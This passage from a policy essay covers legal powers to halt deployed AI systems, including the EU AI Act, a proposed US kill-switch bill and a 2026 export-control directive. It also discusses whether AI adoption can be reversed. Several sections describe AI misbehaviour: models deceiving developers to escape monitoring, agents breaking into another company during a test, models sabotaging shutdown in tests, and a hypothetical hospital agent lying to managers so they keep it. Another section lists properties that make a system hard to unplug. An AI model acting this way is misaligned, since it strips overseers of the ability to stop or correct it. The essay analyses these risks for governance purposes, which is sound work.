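Perez also examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve or when the system may restart.

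Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system while it runs. The other laws mostly restrict a service or its use. For example, California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but other customers can keep using the system. The older Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, so it is unclear who would take charge. Vietnam's more complete law requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and also lets the authorities order a suspension or recall.

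California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain dangerous incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to stop the model. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying development or release, but not for halting a model that customers are already using.

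### The EU's powers, in force and postponed

The EU AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several parties. Many of its rules concern high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Build in a stop button or similar procedure for a human overseer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
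| 20 | Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 79–81 | National authorities, with review by the Commission | Require a risky system that breaks the rules to be corrected, withdrawn or recalled | August 2026 |
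| 82 | National authorities | Require measures against a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous | August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | August 2026 |

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. National authorities already have the powers in Articles 79 to 82, but they may have few rules to enforce against high-risk systems until these duties apply.

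A public authority can order an AI system out of use, but even when all the rules apply, it will not be able to press the stop button that Article 14 requires. Before giving the order, it must normally allow the company up to fifteen working days to act. The deployer's duty to suspend a system depends on its own judgement of the risk. A deployer such as a bank or hospital usually cannot inspect the model, so it relies on information from the provider, which may not want to lose a customer. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, although the original developer may still run the model and be better able to stop it.

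Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state", but the Act does not define the term. A 2013 railway accident in Quebec shows that shutting a machine down can make it dangerous. An engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, relying partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The brakes lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment, fire and explosions killed 47 people.

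The Commission's power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, is the Act's strongest. ChatGPT runs on such a model. Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The request is in effect an order, because a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

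The Commission's AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make commitments the provider offers in those talks legally binding. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if these do not resolve its concerns. Such talks give a provider a chance to correct a misunderstanding, but they are poorly suited to an agent that can do serious damage within hours.

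### The legal basis of the June 2026 directive

The United States has no federal law designed for stopping an AI system. When the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used a Commerce Department export-control directive.

The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on AI, signed a week earlier, set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. The order did not supply a legal basis for the directive, and the section that set up the system could not, by its own terms, be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval.

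Anthropic objected to the order, arguing that the jailbreak that prompted it was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The strongest objection is to the procedure, because nobody outside the dispute can check whether the finding justifies the order when neither is public. The point about other models is weaker, because if they were equally dangerous, that might have been a reason to restrict them too. Waiting for proof of harm would also defeat the purpose of an emergency power, though it is reasonable to ask for some evidence that harm is likely.

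Export law was also an odd way to stop a deployed AI system. It governs who may receive a technology, so an order against foreign access ended up cutting off Americans. Such an order would not have addressed a danger that came only from American users.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would create a dedicated power to order a deployed AI system to stop. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Congressional records list the bill as H.R. 9917. In early October it was still with a House subcommittee.

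The draft of 13 July covers companies that offer an AI system to others if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million. Non-commercial providers are exempt. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. An order to do any of these things could not affect copies of open weights that other people had already downloaded.

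The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

1. someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
2. the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage;
3. the system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
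4. the system escaped control, for example by pursuing an unintended goal or obtaining its own weights without permission.

The response would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had obeyed. The government would verify this. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

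The fine for violating the emergency provisions could be up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. One with revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might be able to pay it for a while.

It is doubtful that the bill addresses both the June withdrawal and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although its sponsors say it does. The withdrawal came after someone found a way past a model's safeguards, which does not clearly fit any of the bill's four triggers. The break-in happened during one of OpenAI's tests, and the draft excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). The draft's definition of such testing requires a controlled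 environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, but OpenAI could answer that they were still in a structured test.

The exclusion exists because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they would do less testing if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. Limiting the exclusion to tests that affect nobody outside the laboratory would protect that work without covering an attack on another company.

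### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, has already forced companies to delete AI models. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, trained a face-recognition model on users' photographs without proper consent. Deleting the photographs alone would have left the company with the model, so in 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed using those users' biometric information. In a 2024 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, a court ordered the company to delete images and the models derived from them, and banned it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

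These orders go further than a suspension, but they are less useful in an emergency because they come after an investigation and punish a company for how it obtained or used data. Compliance is also hard to verify, because weights are easy to copy and further training can disguise where a model came from. Both companies only had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Rite Aid's five-year ban might be easier to enforce, since staff and customers could notice cameras in a shop but not a file on a private computer.

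### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have much clearer powers than AI regulators. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, less than five months after the first. On 13 March, before investigators had established the cause, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, banned American airlines from flying the model and closed American airspace to it. The order took effect immediately, although aircraft already in the air could finish their flights.

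The FAA had statutory power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX without going to court first, but it was the last of the world's main aviation authorities to do so, two days after China and one day after Europe. An agency with a clear legal power may still be slow to use it, and having several independent authorities can help when one hesitates.

The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. The problem involved flight-control software, a sensor, pilot training and the certification process, so fixing it required new software, new training and a fresh review. In November 2020, after 20 months, the agency lifted the ban and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

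Anthropic's models returned to service through similar steps, but no published rule had specified what the company would have to prove or who would decide whether it had. Such a rule will be harder to write for AI than it was for aircraft, because the FAA could check each 737 MAX against an approved design, while regulators have no agreed standard for when an AI model is safe.

### Too little power and too much

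Supporters of emergency powers argue that the government should have them before it needs them. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who points out that no law guarantees that leading AI companies can shut their systems down. Voluntary cooperation can work, but it can easily break down. When internet companies worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, a participant observed that the group could not force members to do anything, because they would leave.

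A stop order can also be a mistake. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though a falling permit rate and the spill itself make it hard to say how much the suspension contributed.

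Governments could also use the power for political ends, such as punishing a company that criticised them or helping its rival. There is no public evidence that the American government did so in June, but the order's secrecy makes this hard to rule out. In China, the rules openly aim to control information. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct violations such as illegal content, so the government can use the same power to stop a dangerous model or one that says things it dislikes.

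Perez proposes an emergency power that would extend to cloud companies and other infrastructure firms, which no present law covers, and would allow orders before serious harm occurs. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, state its reasons, and set the conditions for resuming. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for review but does not include an expiry date or conditions for resuming.

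An expiry date on a stop order lets an authority act on weaker evidence. Suppose that stopping a model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if a suspected danger is real. A five-day order costs $100 million, so it is worth issuing if the chance of danger exceeds 10 per cent. A fifty-day order costs $1 billion and would break even only if the danger were certain. The short order is enough only if experts can find out within five days whether the danger is real, or fix it in that time.

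Someone has to supply that evidence, and the developer usually knows the most about its own model. Perez proposes giving outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge a company's findings. He also proposes that deployers report serious incidents to the authorities and the provider at the same time, whereas the EU AI Act requires them to tell the provider first.

He also wants to reduce the damage when a stop comes too late or interrupts something important. The law could require a delay before an agent's most harmful actions become final, so that someone could cancel a payment or recover a deleted file. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments, without the AI system. These fallbacks would also give an authority less reason to hesitate before ordering a stop.

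## Whether the two kinds of corrigibility are the same

Imagine forty hospitals share an AI agent that books operations, orders drugs and assigns beds. The agent obeys every order to shut down and never tries to talk anyone out of giving one. When the hospitals adopted it, they closed their booking offices and laid off the staff. An inquiry now finds that the agent sends some patients home too early, and that two of them die each month as a result.

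The agent is corrigible because the hospitals can stop it in a second, but their decision to adopt it is not, because they need six months to hire and train people to do its work. Suppose that stopping the agent today would lead to thirty deaths in that time, through cancelled operations and missing drugs, while keeping it running until the new staff are ready would lead to twelve. The hospitals should then keep using it for those six months, even though they know it is harming patients.

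The agent also accepts retraining. If its developer knew how to remove the fault, the hospitals could keep the agent and correct its behaviour. But retraining would not help if the mistake was giving this work to an AI agent at all.

Suppose an agent would do anything it could to avoid shutdown, but it runs on one computer in a locked room, with no network connection, and nobody needs what it produces. Its owner can unplug the computer and lose almost nothing. The agent is not corrigible, but the decision to run it is, at least while the computer stays isolated. If the agent could persuade a visitor to plug in a network cable, its resistance could make that decision harder to reverse.

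### Four combinations

| | Adoption is easy to correct | Adoption is hard to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts correction | It drafts letters in an office whose staff still write their own | It runs forty hospitals that have no fallback |
| The agent resists correction | It runs on one isolated machine that nobody needs | It runs a power grid that nobody can operate by hand |

Neither kind of corrigibility implies the other. The hospitals need a fallback, which better training of the agent would not supply. The power grid needs both a fallback and a different agent. If the agent were trained to obey, the grid would still have no one else to run it, and if human operators were available, they could not take over while the current agent kept them out.

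The two kinds are still connected, because an agent's resistance adds to the control cost and the response time, and so can make a decision less corrigible in Collingridge's sense. How much it adds depends on what the agent can access. Hudson argues that agents which accept updates would let developers correct mistakes after deployment instead of having to succeed at the first attempt. Collingridge wanted the same for technology in general, but Hudson's method corrects only the agent's goals.

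Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list six things that affect whether people can intervene in a dangerous process:

1. whether they can locate it;
2. whether they can observe what it does;
3. whether someone has effective authority to stop it;
4. whether they can isolate or interrupt its parts;
5. how far important services depend on it;
6. whether they have an independent fallback.

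The hospitals do well on the first four factors and badly on the last two. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations in this position, which keep their legal authority and physical access but lack a workable alternative. They don't say how to combine the six factors into a score. Extra capacity can help or hurt. A second copy of the hospital agent might keep the wards running, but if it has the same fault, the hospitals would have to stop it too.

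### How an agent can make itself hard to remove

The 2015 conditions forbid an agent to manipulate or deceive its programmers, but they do not mention its users or the public. Suppose the hospital agent falsely tells managers that booking by hand is dangerous, so that they will renew its contract. It has not manipulated its programmers, but it has made itself harder to remove. The conditions also require the agent to preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down, which might cover this case if "ability" includes having users who can tolerate a shutdown. On a narrower reading, the agent only has to keep the off switch working.

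Developers could extend the ban on manipulation to protect everyone, but Soares and colleagues doubt that penalising manipulation is enough, because an agent with something to gain from influencing people would look for ways that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They would rather build an agent with no incentive to influence people.

An agent can also become indispensable without deceiving anyone. Suppose it correctly reports that closing the booking offices would save £3 million a year, and the managers close them. A rule against creating reliance would prevent this, but it would also rule out most useful work, because people come to rely on things that work well. A narrower rule might require the agent to warn its owners whenever following its advice would remove their fallback.

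Even a system that can only talk may gain power in this way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that such a system gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its answers affect how quickly this happens. Checking at launch that no single answer can do much harm would therefore miss the danger.

There is some evidence that people defer to AI advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority and apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, the potential for such harm rose over time, but the researchers could not establish why. These findings do not show that any assistant was trying to make itself indispensable. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that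 sustained use may erode people's abilities and motivation, which would weaken any fallback that depends on them.

Reliance can be dangerous even if an agent is designed to seek its own shutdown. Conitzer imagines that his shutdown-seeking agent fails to reach its button for years, while people come to depend on the agent, perhaps for their survival. Then it reaches the button and shuts down. People might be able to return to an earlier, weaker model. But if the agent succeeded because of something new in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the earlier model might shut itself down too. Conitzer would reduce this risk with barriers that a system gets through either immediately or never.

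### Systems that people defend

When officials at the British Foreign Office asked Sourbut whether they could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous, he discussed the mechanics of unplugging separately from the system's motives. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, he lists six properties that make any system harder to unplug.

| Property | Why it makes unplugging harder | Who has most reason to want it |
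|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Developers |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its power or the harm it will do | The system itself |
| Robustness | It keeps working when one part fails | Developers |
| Dependence | Removing it would damage other things people value | Developers |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection deter people from stopping it | The system itself |
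| Expansionism | It grows or copies itself | The system itself |

A system with enough of any one of these properties can be very hard to unplug. Developers have commercial reasons to build in three of them, whatever the system's own goals. For example, a company that sells an AI service wants it to survive a power cut, so it runs backup servers, which an authority would also have to switch off.

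Sourbut expects the first obstacles to removing an AI system to be the harm to other people, emotional attachment, and concern for the system's welfare. He thinks the welfare concern is probably misplaced at present, though he adds that nobody knows. The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows how attachment can obstruct a withdrawal. He also asks who "we" are in "can't we just unplug it?", since anyone who would lose from a shutdown has a reason to oppose it.

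Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such people could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc. It would include AI companies, their employees, and other firms and workers whose income depends on AI. Ethyl and DuPont had similar financial reasons to defend leaded petrol, but people did not become emotionally attached to the additive.

### Losing control when every agent obeys

People might also lose the ability to change course without any agent resisting them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this possibility in roughly five steps:

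1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI may come to do most of this work better or more cheaply than people can.
3. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge will then lose out to those that do not.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less money and influence with which to object.
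5. Losses in one area make losses in the others worse, until people can no longer recover their influence.

Americans earn about 60 per cent of national income by working, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so strikes and boycotts can damage the economy. Both would be much less effective if AI did most of the work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also depend less on its citizens' consent. All this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, which is why Kulveit and colleagues consider it insufficient to align individual systems with their designers' intentions.

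Elected bodies could contribute to the loss of human control over an AI. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a superintelligent AI with a strictly limited role in government. It performs so well that legislatures put it in charge of one area after another. Each vote is democratic, but together the votes leave human institutions with little to do. These institutions may keep the legal right to overrule the AI after losing the practical ability to do so. Rost therefore wants identifiable human institutions to hold the power to shut down such a system, and to be able to use that power without needing abilities they lack.

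Jedlička mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues, in their account of gradual disempowerment, assume the public will hardly react. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but not feedback that slows it. People who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to recover it, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and labour protections differ.

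The objection makes a smooth, worldwide loss of control less likely. It does not show that people would regain control, since Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Resistance would probably work best early, while firms still needed the protesters, but nobody knows when that period would end. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice a gradual loss of control until they had given up their authority, and calls for research on how to detect it.

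### The case that AI is easier to correct than earlier technologies

An optimist about correcting AI could argue as follows:

1. A few companies provide the leading AI models.
2. They run these models on computers they control, so one change reaches every user.
3. They can make such a change, or withdraw a model, within hours or days.
4. Users can switch to another model that does much the same work.
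5. A mistake in adopting AI is therefore quicker and cheaper to correct than a mistake in adopting reactors, leaded petrol or CFCs.

AI systems can be corrected faster than older technologies. OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o about a day after concluding that its update was faulty. Germany took almost twelve years to close its last reactors after the 2011 vote to phase out nuclear power, and the United States took more than twenty years to finish removing lead from petrol.

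An order to stop is easier to carry out when there are few providers, but someone still has to give the order. Having few providers helps less than it seems to, since the lead additive also had only a few makers.

The weakest step is from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Switching from one model to another corrects the choice of model but leaves the decision to use AI in place, much as replacing the CFC in a refrigerator with another gas leaves the refrigerator in use. By that comparison, AI is very corrigible, because replacing a model can take an afternoon, while replacing CFCs took years and required new equipment. Giving up AI would be more like giving up refrigeration, which no country attempted. Switching also doesn't help if the other models have the same fault, as happened with the first replacements for CFCs, which also damaged the ozone layer.

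The optimist can reply that society rarely needs to give up a whole technology, because most mistakes will involve a particular model or use. That is probably true of flattery or a badly chosen filter, but it would not be true of a loss of skills or human influence, because any good substitute would have the same effect.

### The case that AI is harder to correct

A pessimist could start from five different premises:

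1. People are adopting AI quickly, so many will rely on it before anyone understands its harms.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.
3. AI has so many uses that withdrawing it would disrupt many kinds of work at once.
4. Countries compete over AI, so none wants to be the first to stop.
5. Some AI systems may act to prevent their own correction.
6. A mistake in adopting AI will therefore be slower and more expensive to correct than earlier mistakes were.

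Fast adoption leaves less time between the first evidence of harm and the loss of the old staff, skills and equipment, although it may also reveal some harms sooner and does not prove deep reliance. Firms may even stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A fallback could then disappear before the AI system meant to replace it arrives.

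General use also has the advantage that people can stop using AI for one task and keep it for others. A hospital that distrusts AI for discharging patients can still use it for typing letters. This is harder if one agent does both jobs, or if the hospital's suppliers and emergency services all depend on the same model. A fault in that model could interrupt the hospital's work and its fallback at the same time.

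Competition discourages restraint but does not always prevent it. Jedlička points out that the United States and China both support AI research partly for military reasons, which makes unilateral withdrawal unattractive. Trade restrictions encouraged countries to join the Montreal Protocol, but a similar agreement on AI would have to deal with military advantages that such restrictions cannot easily offset, and with models that can be transferred without a visible shipment.

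The premise about resistance is the least certain. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that programmers could simply stop and modify the AI systems of the time. Some later models have sabotaged shutdown in artificial tests, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that not every capable system must seek power or resist. They also accept that people can disconnect a model running on known computers. The pessimist can still make the argument without this premise, because the hospital agent was hard to remove even though it resisted no one.

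### Where each argument holds

The optimist is mainly describing a hosted chat service, and the pessimist open-weight models and agents.

| Premise | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few providers | True of the leading models | False once people have copies | Often several firms, each controlling a part |
| Changes within hours | True | Only for users who choose to update | True of a hosted agent's model, but not of everything it has started |
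| Easy substitution | Often true of one model, but not of all AI | Users can switch, but nobody can make them | Harder, because users must also replace its tools, memory and permissions |
| Copyable weights | Only if someone steals or leaks them | True | Depends on its model |
| Resistance to correction | Possible mainly through what it tells users | Depends on how people run it | Most serious, because it can act |

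Fast adoption, general use and competition between states can affect all three. A hosted model may therefore be technically easy to withdraw but hard for a country to give up.

The older technologies are imperfect guides to AI. Closing a reactor early wastes most of what its owner spent, but the computers that run a hosted model can also run its replacement, so withdrawing one model wastes little money. Withdrawing AI altogether would waste much more. Reactors are also easy to find and count. Hosted models in large data centres may be too, but copies of open weights are not.

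When a country stopped selling leaded petrol, new lead emissions from cars soon stopped because drivers used up the remaining fuel, although old lead stayed in the soil. By contrast, people can keep using an open-weight model after downloads end, because they can run the copies they already have as often as they like and make more.

CFCs also stayed in use after sales ended, inside refrigerators and foam, but a refrigerator could not make more of the gas it held. Scientists could detect illegal production from air samples taken in another country. A model running on a private computer releases nothing comparable, so an authority that banned it would have no similar way to check whether people had stopped using it.
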